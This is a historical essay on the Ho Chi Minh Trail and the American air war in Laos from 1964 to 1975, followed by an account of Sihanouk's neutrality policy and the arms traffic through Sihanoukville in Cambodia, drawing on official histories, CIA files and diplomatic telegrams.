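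Hanoi violated the agreement earlier and on a far larger scale than Washington did. Its violation also went more directly against the agreement's purpose, since neutral territory was supposed to exclude any army that stayed to guard a supply route. Better American conduct would probably not have changed that, because North Vietnam needed the Trail for its war in the South whether or not the CIA was feeding the Hmong. But the secret army made it harder for Washington to demand thorough inspections, because inspectors free to travel throughout Laos could have visited Long Tieng as well as Tchepone.

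## The Ho Chi Minh Trail and the air war in Laos, 1964–1975

### How the Trail worked

The Ho Chi Minh Trail began as jungle footpaths that Viet Minh bands had used since the 1940s. By the late 1960s North Vietnam had turned them into a road system. Trucks entered Laos through a few mountain passes, of which Mu Gia was the northernmost, and drove south along the forested western slopes of the Annamite mountains. The exits into South Vietnam ran from just below the 17th parallel to the point where Laos, Cambodia and South Vietnam meet, some 500 kilometres south. In *The Air War in Southeast Asia* (1993), Gilster, who analysed the bombing for the US Air Force during the war, puts the network at 3,500 kilometres of motorable road by the summer of 1971.

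Most of these roads were dirt tracks eighteen feet wide. An estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people ran, repaired and defended them. They served in units called Binh Trams, each responsible for one area, with its own truck drivers, engineers and anti-aircraft gunners. Most drivers shuttled along the same short stretch night after night, until they knew it thoroughly, and passed their cargo on to the next unit. They set out soon after dark and mostly stopped by three in the morning, which left time to unload and hide everything before daylight. Bright moonlight let them drive without headlights, and low cloud hid them from aircraft. Moving each load between many trucks took a great deal of labour, but each truck carried only about four tons, so the loss of any one made little difference.

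Monsoon rain made the trail's roads nearly impassable between June and October, so North Vietnam moved most of its supplies from November to May, when southern Laos was dry.

The communist forces in South Vietnam needed little from the Trail. American military intelligence estimated that they needed an average of 240 tons of supplies a day, of which 205 tons was food. They obtained about four-fifths of the food inside South Vietnam and Cambodia. By Gilster's account, the Trail had to deliver only about 35 tons a day, or nine truckloads, including the weapons and ammunition that they could not get elsewhere. The analysts admitted that their figures could be wrong by a factor of two, but even eighteen truckloads would have been a small part of the traffic, since between 500 and 1,000 trucks were moving in Laos on a dry-season night in 1970 or 1971.

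North Vietnam had few other ways to send those truckloads. From November 1968 an understanding with the United States barred it from moving men and supplies directly across the demilitarized zone, the strip along the 17th parallel between the two Vietnams. In 1970 Cambodia closed the port of Kompong Som, which had received much of the supplies for the southern part of South Vietnam. The Trail then had to supply communist forces throughout South Vietnam and in Cambodia.

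The 1962 agreement obliged its signatories only to consult if Lao neutrality was violated, a trivial penalty compared with the almost nine years of American bombing that North Vietnam endured. Gilster points out that other communist countries replaced the trucks and supplies, so the main material burden on North Vietnam was the diversion of people and machinery that it needed for rebuilding at home. Casualties were heavy, but not heavy enough to stop the traffic. A government that accepted all this would hardly have abandoned the Trail to avoid a critical report from the ICC.

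### The war in the north

The United States fought two air wars in Laos. In the south it bombed the Trail. In the north, under the code name Barrel Roll, it supported government troops and the Hmong army of Vang Pao against the Pathet Lao and the North Vietnamese. The Air Force study *Barrel Roll, 1968-73* (Lamy, 1996) describes the northern campaign as the "price of admission" for the southern one. Souvanna Phouma's government cared about the Plain of Jars and the Mekong valley but had little interest in the jungle along the Vietnamese border, which it did not control. American aircraft defended the plain and the valley in return for access to the Trail.

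Barrel Roll began in December 1964 with two missions a week, each of no more than four aircraft. In April 1965 the Americans made the southern part of the area a separate campaign, Steel Tiger. That month they ranked northern Laos last in the allocation of aircraft, behind South Vietnam, North Vietnam and the Trail. For the next three years, most of the jets that bombed northern Laos were returning to Thailand from North Vietnam with unused bombs. Slower propeller aircraft, which could stay over a battle longer, provided most of the close support.

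The ground war followed the seasons. In the dry months the North Vietnamese and the Pathet Lao advanced on the Plain of Jars from the northeast, stretching their supply lines along a few bad roads. When the rains came, Vang Pao counterattacked. His army had about 10,000 men by the end of 1963 and grew considerably afterwards. It depended on American-chartered aircraft, which moved men and rice between some 200 rough airstrips, and on bombing in place of heavy artillery. Thailand sent gunners and later battalions of "volunteers", whom the United States paid for.

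The Americans also used northern Laos to attack North Vietnam. On Phou Pha Thi, a mountain near the border, they installed a radar that guided bombers to targets around Hanoi in bad weather. Installing it broke the 1962 promise about the use of Lao territory, which North Vietnam was also breaking on the Trail. North Vietnamese commandos captured the site in March 1968.

The fighting then grew much larger. Vang Pao took the Plain of Jars in the summer of 1969 with the support of very heavy bombing, and lost it again the following February. North Vietnamese troops then attacked his headquarters at Long Tieng, where Thai units became essential to the defence because the Hmong were running out of men. Edgar Buell, an American aid worker who lived among the Hmong, had already described the shortage to the journalist Robert Shaplen in 1968. In one group of 300 recruits, nearly a third were fourteen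 or younger, and almost none were between sixteen and thirty-five because, Buell said, the men of that age were dead.

Lamy judges Barrel Roll effective because it served American objectives in Southeast Asia. That judgment is fair if the objective was to keep a friendly government in Vientiane for as long as the United States needed permission to bomb the Trail. But Lamy also says the northern war was meant to preserve Laos as a neutral country, and it failed to do that.

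### Bombing the Trail

Until 1968 the bombing of southern Laos was secondary to the bombing of North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson stopped bombing the North on 1 November 1968, and on the same day the Air Force began Commando Hunt, a series of seven campaigns that lasted until the spring of 1972. In the first dry season, fighters and other attack aircraft averaged 399 strikes a day, and B-52 heavy bombers averaged 22.

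Trees and darkness hid most of the targets, so the Air Force relied on a surveillance system called Igloo White. Fighters dropped strings of six to eight sensors beside known roads to detect truck noise or ground vibration. An aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts used computers to track truck movements and sent aircraft to intercept. The most effective aircraft were gunships, which were transport aircraft fitted with night-vision equipment and cannon. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, puts the cost of the sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion. Laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications cost another $450 million, and running the system cost about $200 million a year.

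The sensors could monitor only the roads that the Americans already knew about, and the full network may eventually have reached 12,000 miles of roads and paths and 1,000 miles of pipeline. A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said that his men could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. They could then search for the sensor and destroy it, avoid it, or play it a recording of truck noises.

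Intelligence officers used the sensor counts, along with reports from pilots and from watchers on the ground, to estimate how much entered Laos and how much came out. Gilster gives these figures for the four dry seasons:

| Dry season | Tons entering Laos | Tons reaching the far border | Share arriving | Trucks reported destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 45,000 | 8,500 | 19% | 6,000 |
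| 1969–70 | 54,000 | 19,000 | 35% | 10,000 |
| 1970–71 | 61,000 | 7,000 | 11% | 20,000 |
| 1971–72 | 31,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 10,000 |

The truck figures are hard to believe. Intelligence estimates put the North Vietnamese fleet in Laos at only 2,500 to 3,000 trucks in 1970 and 1971, so the claim for 1970–71 amounts to destroying or damaging the whole fleet about seven times in one season. Gilster notes that a truck counted as "damaged" if it had only been hit, and that about 60 per cent of the trucks listed stopped working. That would still mean some 12,000 disabled trucks in 1970–71, twice as many as North Vietnam had acquired in any of the previous three years. The Air Force later tightened its criteria and cut that season's total by 1,500 trucks.

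The supply figures are also doubtful. Thomas Thayer, who ran an office that analysed the war for the Pentagon, concluded that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the Trail reached the battlefield. The Air Force's figures imply that only about a fifth did. Major General George Keegan, who headed Air Force intelligence for the theatre in 1968 and 1969, thought that bombing could stop perhaps 10 to 15 per cent, which is much closer to Thayer's estimate. The people who ran the Trail probably ate some of the missing cargo. At a kilogram of food a day each, 50,000 people would have eaten 9,000 tons in six months.

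The disagreement matters less than it seems, because North Vietnam needed so few supplies. In 1970–71, the bombers' best season, 7,000 tons reached the border, or about 34 tons a day, almost exactly the estimated minimum it needed. Three times the minimum had arrived the previous season. North Vietnam could also choose when to fight, so it could save supplies during quiet months. By March 1972 it had enough in place to invade South Vietnam with tanks and heavy artillery.

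The invasion surprised some of the Air Force's analysts. C. V. Sturdevant, one of the investigators, told his commander that the estimates had been wrong because the sensors covered only the known truck roads, and much of the equipment had probably come by other routes. Gilster is more favourable to the bombing and suggests that Hanoi may have attacked because its stocks were falling, but admits that nobody can confirm this without North Vietnamese records. He concludes that the campaign did damage that North Vietnam could tolerate. Nalty is harsher, writing that the airmen had spent almost five years and billions of dollars trying "to do the impossible".

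### Why everyone kept up the pretence

Throughout these years all the governments involved still spoke of Lao neutrality as if it existed. Souvanna Phouma had the most to lose by admitting otherwise. In *Sibling Rivalry*, Wolfson-Ford (2023) uses Souvanna's private diaries to show how far he cooperated with the bombing. His government gave its authorisation in a memorandum of 21 May 1964, and he later approved attacks on the Trail as well. Sullivan, who succeeded Unger as American ambassador at the end of 1964, reminded Washington that new programmes and targets needed Lao approval. Souvanna sometimes halted the bombing. He put Khang Khay, the main Pathet Lao town on the Plain of Jars, off limits, and demanded a damage report when American aircraft hit it by mistake.

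Wolfson-Ford concludes that the Royal Lao Government shares responsibility for the bombing and that Souvanna took part in its daily direction. The first claim is well supported, but the second probably overstates his role, at least in choosing individual targets. Souvanna could refuse, but Americans drew up the target list. An account in The Harvard Crimson describes a weekly meeting at Udorn in Thailand where representatives of the ambassador, the Air Force and the CIA picked twenty to fifty targets and sent them to the ambassador for final approval.

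Souvanna continued to insist on silence. Sullivan complained that Souvanna made him "behave just like the DRV [North Vietnamese] ambassador and deny it all". Hanoi had been denying its military presence in Laos for more than a decade. It presented the war in South Vietnam as a local uprising, and admitting that its army was running a supply road through a neutral country would have discredited that claim.

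Souvanna also kept Soviet support for his government because he was seen as a neutralist. The Soviet Union was still co-chairman of the 1962 settlement and had an embassy in Vientiane. Sullivan was sure that if Souvanna admitted to the bombing, Moscow would denounce him and might break relations, and that North Vietnam might then overrun the country. Moscow could ignore the air war as long as nobody announced it. Recognising Souvanna also let Moscow keep a part in any future settlement without confronting its ally, Hanoi.

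Washington had the same diplomatic reasons for secrecy, and some domestic ones. In June 1964 the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Laos* told diplomats to keep repeating that the American objective was to preserve the Geneva agreement. If anyone asked about the civilian aircraft and pilots supplying government troops, they were to describe the operation as "mercenary Air America and not US Government". When reporters questioned Johnson about the bombing in January 1965, he said only that the United States was known to be helping the Lao government defend itself.

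Official silence about the bombing mainly kept information from the American public and from Congress, which was funding the war, since North Vietnam and the villagers being bombed already knew about it. A Senate subcommittee held closed hearings in October 1969. Sullivan maintained that year that the United States had "no defense commitment—written, stated, or understood" to the Lao government. This was literally true, but American aircraft had been defending that government for five years. President Richard Nixon publicly acknowledged the air war in March 1970.

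### Whether the pretence limited the war

The strongest evidence that Laos's neutrality restrained the United States is that Washington never sent an army to block the Trail. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam until 1968, believed that at most four divisions, three of them American, could have done so, but he never got permission to try. The 1962 agreement ruled out an American military headquarters in Laos, so the ambassador ran the war there. The State Department identifies the Trail as the main source of friction between the diplomats in Vientiane and the generals in Vietnam. Ambassador William Sullivan opposed sending American troops because he expected this to open a second front. He also resisted unrestricted bombing of civilian targets and banned napalm in populated areas.

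Other causes would have kept the troops out in later years. Nalty points out that by 1968, when Westmoreland's plan got serious consideration, the American public was turning against the war and its casualties. The United States began to withdraw from Vietnam in 1969, and that December Congress barred American ground combat troops from Laos. The pretence of neutrality therefore probably made the most difference between 1965 and 1968, when the United States had the soldiers to invade and the ambassador could still argue that an invasion would destroy the Geneva settlement.

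The 1962 agreement on Laos's neutrality did not keep out other armies. North Vietnam had tens of thousands of people on the Trail, and in February 1971 South Vietnamese divisions crossed the border with American air support to cut the Trail. They reached Tchepone, suffered heavy losses and left within two months. North Vietnam did stop short of seizing Vientiane, but its reasons may have had nothing to do with the agreement. It did not need the Mekong valley to run the Trail, and an attack there might have brought in Thailand and the United States.

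Neutrality gave Laos very little protection from air attack. When Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, the aircraft moved to Laos, which was then heavily bombed while North Vietnam was mostly spared. Secrecy made this easier, because no American official had to defend the bombing of Laos in public the way Johnson had to defend the bombing of the North. The pretence of neutrality limited the number of American soldiers in Laos, but it also removed public scrutiny, one of the few checks on the air war there.

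### The toll

The United States dropped two million tons of bombs on Laos, roughly two-thirds of a ton for each of the country's about three million people. According to the Library of Congress country study, most of the bombs fell on the Trail, where few Lao lived. Lamy counts 551,552 attack flights by fighters between 1965 and 1973, excluding B-52 flights. The United States lost 493 aircraft and more than 400 servicemen.

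The northern bombing did the most harm to civilians because it struck farming country. Fred Branfman, an American aid worker who spoke Lao, collected accounts and drawings from people who had fled the Plain of Jars and published them in 1972 as *Voices from the Plain of Jars*. The refugees describe abandoning their villages for holes and trenches in the forest, farming at night because aircraft attacked anything that moved by day, and losing relatives, buffalo and rice stores to the bombs. Branfman opposed the war and chose which accounts to print, but they agree closely with one another, and the refugees were living in camps controlled by the Royal Lao Government, where they had nothing to gain by blaming its ally, the United States.

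Souvanna and his half-brother Souphanouvong, who were on opposite sides, wrote to each other about the bombing. Wolfson-Ford found 36 letters from 1963 to 1970 in Souvanna's diaries, 28 of them by Souphanouvong. Souphanouvong, whose own house in Khang Khay was bombed, repeatedly begged for the attacks to stop, but Souvanna did not stop them. When bombs killed civilians, he and King Savang Vatthana told Sullivan that the campaign was too important to end. The correspondence deteriorated into insults and death threats, and stopped between April 1968 and April 1970.

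Wolfson-Ford argues that the quarrel prolonged the war, because the brothers had negotiated a coalition in 1957 and might have done so again. They discussed peace talks in December 1964, but none took place. A friendlier correspondence probably would not have achieved much. Souphanouvong could not have offered a North Vietnamese withdrawal, and Souvanna could not have persuaded the Americans to leave the Trail alone while the North Vietnamese army was using it.

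Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates for the whole war in Laos, including soldiers on both sides, run from a few tens of thousands to about 200,000. The government kept poor records even in the areas it held, and it did not hold most of the places where the bombs fell. Refugee numbers are also uncertain, but a common estimate is that the fighting and bombing drove about a quarter of the population from their homes at one time or another. The Hmong suffered disproportionately, and Lamy writes of the loss of a generation. Unexploded bombs kept killing people after the war.

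### The 1973 agreement and the Pathet Lao victory

In January 1973 the United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in Paris. It required all foreign troops to leave Laos and Cambodia, but in practice it meant the Americans were going home. Souvanna had to settle quickly, and on 21 February his government and the Pathet Lao signed an agreement in Vientiane. Foisie (1973) reported the terms in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Laos Gets 3rd Chance at Peace in 19 Years*. The two sides would form a coalition with equal representation within thirty days, and Souvanna would remain prime minister. Within sixty days, foreign forces would leave and the two sides would exchange prisoners. Many of the 1962 provisions on the withdrawal of foreign armies would apply again.

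The Pathet Lao kept the two-thirds of the country they already held. The agreement named the United States and Thailand as helping the Vientiane government but did not mention North Vietnam, which had by far the largest foreign army in Laos. The peace terms thus included the pretence that North Vietnamese troops were not there. The American embassy, which had directed a war for nearly a decade, now claimed to have no role in Lao affairs. A spokesman refused to give reporters even an unofficial version of the agreement because it was "a foreign document".

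No outside state signed the cease-fire agreement, whereas thirteen had signed the 1962 agreement with Laos. The Library of Congress study describes the ICC as more powerless than ever to verify compliance. Once the bombing stopped, North Vietnamese and Pathet Lao convoys could move freely. American aircraft returned for a few strikes after the worst cease-fire violations, which allowed the Pathet Lao to accuse the United States of breaking the agreement. Souvanna withdrew the government's T-28s from Long Tieng to Vientiane, and without them the Hmong could not counter North Vietnamese artillery.

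The coalition took office in April 1974, more than a year late. Its political programme was a *Project for the Construction of Peace, Independence, Neutrality, Democracy, Unity, and Prosperity*. The agreement gave the Pathet Lao a share of the security forces in Vientiane and Luang Prabang. They could now operate openly in both cities, but their rivals could not operate in the Pathet Lao zone.

The fall of Phnom Penh and Saigon to communist forces in April 1975 convinced the Lao rightists that they would be next. Their leading ministers and generals fled to Thailand in May as the Pathet Lao advanced and organised demonstrations in the towns. On 14 May the CIA flew Vang Pao out of Long Tieng with a small fraction of his followers, and tens of thousands of other Hmong later tried to reach Thailand on foot. Souvanna ordered his remaining troops not to resist, and the Pathet Lao took over the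 Mekong towns with little fighting. On 2 December 1975, with Vietnamese troops still in the country, the Pathet Lao abolished the monarchy and proclaimed the Lao People's Democratic Republic. Souphanouvong became its president, and Kaysone Phomvihan, the party leader, became prime minister.

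## Sihanouk's neutrality in Cambodia, 1954–1968

Cambodia declared its own neutrality and never had an agreement like the 1962 treaty that made Laos neutral. In 1957 its National Assembly passed a law declaring the country neutral and ruling out military alliances. No other government had promised to respect or defend that neutrality. Cambodia was a non-aligned state that also claimed the rights of a neutral in the war next door.

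In some ways Cambodia was better placed than Laos, since no communist faction held border provinces or a veto in the cabinet, but its policy depended on Sihanouk. After abdicating in March 1955, he founded a political movement called the Sangkum and dominated the country under various titles until 1970. He resigned as premier three times in the two years after the abdication, generally over small matters that he took as criticism, according to Taylor's *Prince Sihanouk and the New Order in Southeast Asia*, a CIA study from about 1964. In 1958, offended by his reception on a visit to Bangkok, he recognised communist China.

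Taylor thought that Sihanouk's personal hostility to the United States largely determined his foreign policy. Other American analysts thought he was adapting to the future he expected, and their view explains more of what he did. His temper affected the timing of his decisions more than their direction. Sihanouk believed that the communists would win in Vietnam. In a 1962 magazine article, he predicted that Cambodia would itself one day become a "People's Republic", and he cited Poland as a country that had kept its identity inside the Soviet bloc. He most feared that Thailand and Vietnam would divide Cambodia between them.

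### Aid from both blocs

According to Jespersen's *Cambodia at War*, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told Sihanouk that he could not be "a Switzerland in Asia" and had to choose a side. Sihanouk found Dulles arrogant and denounced SEATO, but he accepted American economic and military aid, which began in 1955 and reached about $30 million a year. In February 1956 he made the first of several visits to Beijing, where he got on well with Zhou Enlai. France continued to provide military help, and in April 1963 he accepted MiG aircraft and anti-aircraft guns from the Soviet Union. The 1954 agreement allowed all of this, and each donor had a reason not to drive him towards the other side.

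Cambodia's neighbours distrusted its neutrality and had border disputes with it. Thailand and South Vietnam backed Son Ngoc Thanh, a former premier whose armed followers became known as the Khmer Serei, or Free Khmer. The Diplomat's *When the US Tried to Orchestrate a Coup in Cambodia* (2024) reports that some American diplomats in Saigon and Bangkok discouraged this support, while American intelligence generally encouraged it. In February 1959 Sihanouk crushed a revolt by Dap Chhuon, a provincial strongman whom Thailand and South Vietnam had financed. China and France had warned him of the plot. Interrogations afterwards revealed that the CIA had been in contact with Dap Chhuon, and Sihanouk brought this up in speeches for years.

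Sihanouk broke relations with South Vietnam in August 1963, having already broken them with Thailand. On 5 November, days after the coup that killed President Diem, he threatened to end American aid unless Khmer Serei radio broadcasts stopped by the end of the year. The broadcasts stopped for more than a week, and he seemed to be reconsidering. Then two captured Khmer Serei men testified that the Americans had given the transmitters to the South Vietnamese, who had passed them on. Sihanouk took this as proof of American treachery and cancelled the aid. Jespersen writes that Sihanouk also acted because some of his officers were growing dependent on the United States, and such dependence had not saved Diem.

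China responded by promising full support if the United States or its "vassals" invaded Cambodia. The promise did not cover an attack by North Vietnam, the neighbour Sihanouk most expected to have to coexist with. In January 1964 France agreed to replace some of the lost military equipment. South Vietnamese and American forces continued their border attacks, and in May 1965 Sihanouk broke off diplomatic relations with Washington. Australia then represented American interests in Cambodia.

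### The guarantee he could not get

From 1960 onwards Sihanouk repeatedly asked for an international conference to guarantee Cambodia's neutrality and territory. The American embassy explained his thinking in the spring of 1964 in the *Telegram From the Embassy in Cambodia to the Department of State*. He thought it dangerous to rely on his neighbours' promises alone, so he wanted commitments from every other government likely to matter in the region as well as his neighbours. Each great power would be responsible for its own clients. An American commitment would restrain Thailand and South Vietnam, and Chinese and Soviet commitments would restrain Hanoi.

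Sihanouk's plan failed partly because it required Thailand and South Vietnam to recognise borders that they disputed. Taylor faults him for doing nothing to make a conference acceptable to them. The United States would not press its two allies very hard. The embassy also objected that, even if Sihanouk kept his word, he could not stop the communist delegations from using a conference on Cambodia to propose neutralizing South Vietnam. It recommended that the United States refuse to attend under any circumstances and instead offer a statement of respect for Cambodia's neutrality within whatever borders the neighbours agreed on. That would have left the borders, Sihanouk's main concern, unsettled. China and North Vietnam had not offered the guarantees he hoped for either.

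Sihanouk then sought recognition of the existing borders from one government at a time. North Vietnam gave it in 1967, as did the National Liberation Front (NLF), the communist-led movement in South Vietnam whose fighters the Americans called the Viet Cong. *Further Incidents on Cambodian-South Vietnamese Border* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1970) lists Britain, Japan, India and Australia among those that followed in early 1968. Australia had offered an assurance in 1967 that did not specify where the borders were, and Cambodia had rejected it. At the end of 1968 the United States had still not made an acceptable declaration. Even the strongest declarations only promised to respect the borders, so Cambodia still had no guarantor.

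### The bargain with the Vietnamese communists

The embassy's 1964 telegram also explains why Sihanouk would not join South Vietnam in policing the border. He expected South Vietnam to survive only a short time, so cooperation would not have protected him for long, and it would have given Hanoi an excuse to punish him after a communist victory. He made an arrangement with the communists instead.

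Sihanouk first accommodated the Vietnamese communists by tolerating their camps in Cambodia. Reports of a secret understanding go back to 1954, but the evidence is much firmer for the mid-1960s. *Letter to the Honorable W. F. Raborn from George Ball* cites American intelligence studies that found rest camps, training areas, hospitals, workshops and depots on the Cambodian side of the border. Communist units could withdraw to these sanctuaries after fighting in South Vietnam. By the late 1960s, according to *The War* (2024), air reconnaissance and cross-border patrols had identified about fifteen suspected base areas along the frontier, from the mountains of the northeast, where the Ho Chi Minh Trail came out of Laos, to the more populated farmland further south.

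The communists also needed rice. Their buyers paid more than the Cambodian government did, so farmers and traders sold to them on the black market. From early 1966 Cambodia took part in Chinese programmes that supplied the communists with mainly non-military goods. According to a North Vietnamese army history quoted in *Good Questions, Wrong Answers* (Ahern, 2004), Hanoi set up a supply unit, Rear Services Group 17, inside Cambodia in July 1966. It traded as the Hak Ly company and opened purchasing offices around the country. *The Sihanoukville Route*, an American summary, puts total rice deliveries at 61,000 tons.

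One of the CIA's informants said that Sihanouk had agreed in principle to the arms deliveries on a visit to Beijing in November 1965, and that an agreement with Zhou in mid-1966 had set the amount at 20,000 tons. The first Chinese arms ship reached Sihanoukville, Cambodia's new deep-water port, in December 1966. Cambodian soldiers supervised the unloading, and trucks took the cargo to an army depot at Kompong Speu, on the road to Phnom Penh. Much of it travelled on Highway 4, which the United States had built as an aid project. Convoys then carried the arms to delivery points near the border. Two informants quoted in the CIA's *Cambodian Problem* (1969) said that Cambodian soldiers drove the trucks, hid the boxes under bananas and arrived around midnight.

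Sihanouk almost certainly approved the traffic. According to the CIA file, Zhou and the Cambodian defence minister, Lon Nol, arranged it with Sihanouk's consent, and officers under Lon Nol ran it. *Gunrunning in Cambodia*, a 1970 magazine article, blames a clique around Sihanouk's wife, Monique, and describes Lon Nol as aware of the business but powerless to stop it. By then Lon Nol had overthrown Sihanouk and become an American ally, so he had good reason to play down his part. The CIA's version is more believable because the army could not have stored and moved so much without its minister's cooperation.

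Cambodia received several things in return:

- The Cambodian army kept some of the arms. Records that the CIA later obtained show about 459 tons taken as a cut, in addition to 822 tons of ordinary military aid.
- An official Vietnamese history published in 1995 says that Hanoi paid more than $50 million in port fees and transport charges. That was less than two years' worth of the American aid that Sihanouk had given up. Individual officers and traders also profited.
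- North Vietnam and the NLF recognised Cambodia's borders, which the United States and South Vietnam had not done.
- The Vietnamese communists promised to stay out of Cambodian politics. As long as Sihanouk was useful to them, they and China also had a reason to discourage the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists, from rebelling.

In June 1969 Sihanouk said that the Vietnamese communists had also promised in writing to leave when the war ended. Cambodia could not enforce this promise on its own. Lon Nol estimated that 35,000 to 40,000 foreign troops were in the country in late September 1969. The whole Cambodian army had numbered about 35,000 at the start of 1968.

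### How much came through the port

American intelligence was divided for more than three years over the importance of the port of Sihanoukville. The military command in Saigon thought that most of the arms for communist forces in the southern half of South Vietnam came through the port, while CIA analysts in Washington thought that most came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. In July 1968 the CIA still judged that the military cargo landing at Sihanoukville was consistent with the Cambodian army's needs. A team from Washington visited Saigon late that year and accepted that Cambodian officers were smuggling arms on more than a small scale. It also suggested that Sihanouk probably knew, but it could not agree with the military on the quantities.

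The dispute ended after the coup of March 1970, when Les Kosem, the Cambodian officer who had managed the shipments, gave the CIA his records. They came to some 12,000 pages. Mobley (2024), in *Cambodia’s Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, compares them with the earlier estimates:

| Source | Estimate of deliveries to Sihanoukville |
|---|---|
| Military command, December 1968 | More than 13,000 tons of arms and other material |
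| CIA internal studies, same 21-month period | 1,600–1,700 tons of arms at least; 7,000–8,000 tons with possible cargoes |
| Military command, mid-1970 | 17,800 tons of arms |
| CIA, mid-1970 | 7,100 tons of arms |
| Cambodian records, December 1966–April 1969 | 21,000 tons of arms, out of 21,600 tons of military supplies |

About 18,000 tons went on to communist bases along the border, an average of roughly 20 tons a day. The CIA estimated in 1968 that communist forces in the southern part of South Vietnam needed less than 7 tons of munitions a day. Only about 850 tons reached these bases overland through Laos. Bombing the Trail could do little to stop arms from reaching the most populous half of South Vietnam, because they were arriving by sea.

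The CIA's analysts were in some ways more careful than the military's. Early reports of arms at the port described traffic that did not yet exist, and informants contradicted each other. The Saigon command seems to have treated many weak reports as strong evidence, and it sometimes mistook grain shipments for arms. But Ahern shows that the CIA applied much stricter standards to reports about the port than to its own theory about the Trail, for which it had almost no direct evidence south of Laos. In July 1969 one informant said that Cambodia, normally a rice exporter, was facing a shortage. Analysts thought this absurd and trusted his arms figures even less, but three months later Cambodia had to import rice.

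Sihanouk's reputation as a neutral also misled the analysts, which helped to conceal the arms traffic that was destroying his neutrality. They assumed that he would not risk American bombing by letting arms through, and that Hanoi would not depend on a route he could close. But Hanoi could use the route without depending on it, because it could always go back to the Trail. Politics probably played a part as well. One member of the 1968 team told Ahern that he had wanted to defend the Trail theory because he thought the military was looking for a reason to attack Cambodia.

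### The Samlaut revolt and the turn towards Washington

The bargain led to unrest in the countryside. Black-market sales to the Vietnamese deprived the government of rice for export, a major source of its income. In 1967 it sent soldiers to buy the crop at a fixed price much lower than the black market's, sometimes at gunpoint. In April farmers around Samlaut, in the northwestern province of Battambang, killed several soldiers and attacked government posts. Local communists encouraged the revolt but did not necessarily lead it, according to Quillette's *Kissinger and Cambodia*. Sihanouk responded with artillery, aircraft and militias that he paid for each severed head. About a thousand people died, by Quillette's estimate.

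The government had suppressed the revolt by June, but fighting resumed at the end of the year. The Khmer Rouge leaders began a wider armed campaign in January 1968, against Chinese and Vietnamese advice. By December rebels were active in 11 of the country's 19 provinces, though in mid-1969 Keesing's estimated their number at only about 1,500. Sihanouk's friendship with Beijing and Hanoi was supposed to prevent such a revolt. He suspected Chinese and Vietnamese involvement, though he may have been wrong about their role in starting it.

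Sihanouk also had to worry about the Americans, who had half a million troops in Vietnam and were growing impatient with the communist sanctuaries in Cambodia. *U.S. Seeks Talks With Cambodia*, a newspaper report, describes a note Washington sent him on 4 December 1967 expressing concern about communist use of the border. His government replied on 24 December with a categorical denial. Within days, however, he said publicly that he would not send his army against Americans who crossed the border in "hot pursuit" of a retreating enemy, according to The Press' *Cambodia Grants U.S. ‘Hot Pursuit’ Rights* (1968). He added that this was not an invitation to cross, and that he would fight if the Americans seized territory and refused to give it back. The headline overstated his position, because he had not granted the Americans a right to enter.

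### The Bowles mission

Chester Bowles, the American ambassador to India, went to Phnom Penh in January 1968 to negotiate. His report of 12 January, *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, describes the talks as friendly and Sihanouk as concerned above all with Cambodia's survival. Sihanouk agreed to ask the ICC for mobile inspection teams, fixed posts and helicopters. He asked the Americans for regular information on suspected Vietnamese positions and promised to pass it to the ICC, send his own troops to inspect the sites, and remove any intruders they found. He also wanted to restore diplomatic relations with the United States, after which an American military attaché could travel anywhere in Cambodia.

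In return his negotiator, Son Sann, asked for "flat assurances" that American and South Vietnamese forces would not enter Cambodia again. Bowles refused. He said the United States had no wish to infringe on Cambodian territory but could not guarantee there would be no incidents, and that hot pursuit was "not an issue". Son Sann eventually accepted this. The two sides agreed on better inspection but left border crossings unresolved.

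They soon disagreed about what Bowles had promised. According to Time's *Cambodia Border Incident*, the joint communiqué committed the United States to do everything possible to avoid acts of aggression against Cambodia. Sihanouk took this as a firm promise that American troops would stay out. On 18 January an American and South Vietnamese patrol crossed the border during a fight and, by Cambodia's account, killed three Cambodian soldiers. More incidents followed throughout the year. In June two American helicopters machine-gunned a village and killed 14 people.

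The inspections made little progress either. Bowles had expected difficulties with the Soviet Union, Poland and perhaps India, which together could obstruct any strengthening of the ICC. Sihanouk's interest also faded. In May 1969 a semi-official Cambodian magazine reported that the government did not want the commission to concern itself with Viet Cong infiltration. In October the government asked the ICC to leave by the end of the year, citing its cost.

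### Whether Sihanouk consented

The United States began secretly bombing Cambodia in March 1969. When the bombing became public, officials of Richard Nixon's administration claimed that Sihanouk had approved it, citing his public statement on hot pursuit and his private talks with Bowles. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later quoted an American record in which Sihanouk said he would shut his eyes to pursuit in areas where no Cambodians lived. The officials also pointed out that Sihanouk had restored relations with Washington in June 1969, while the bombing was going on.

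The records of the Bowles mission give much less support to a claim of formal consent. The State Department's editors write in a note to *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State* that the two sides reached no agreement on hot pursuit. Jespersen finds no evidence that Sihanouk ever agreed to the bombing. At a press conference on 28 March 1969, Sihanouk said he opposed any intervention by the American air force because it would kill Cambodian civilians and not the Viet Cong.

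Sihanouk was probably willing to ignore small ground operations against Vietnamese troops in empty border areas, and he let the Americans know it. He may also have decided not to protest about bombs that fell only on Vietnamese camps. But neither the Bowles telegram nor the communiqué contains any agreement to heavy bombers attacking fixed targets for fourteen months, which is very different from troops chasing an enemy a short way across the border. His silence is weak evidence of consent, because he could not have stopped the bombers.

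### Was Cambodia still neutral?

The best argument for Sihanouk's policy is that most Cambodians lived in peace for about fifteen years while neighboring countries were at war. The journalist Henry Kamm, whom Jespersen quotes, harshly criticized Sihanouk's corruption and intolerance but still considered this peace his main achievement. By 1968 Laos had been under American bombing for four years. In Cambodia the foreign war was mostly confined to the border, although raids killed people there every year. Joining the American side would probably have brought the North Vietnamese army further into the country, and Sihanouk could not have expelled it.

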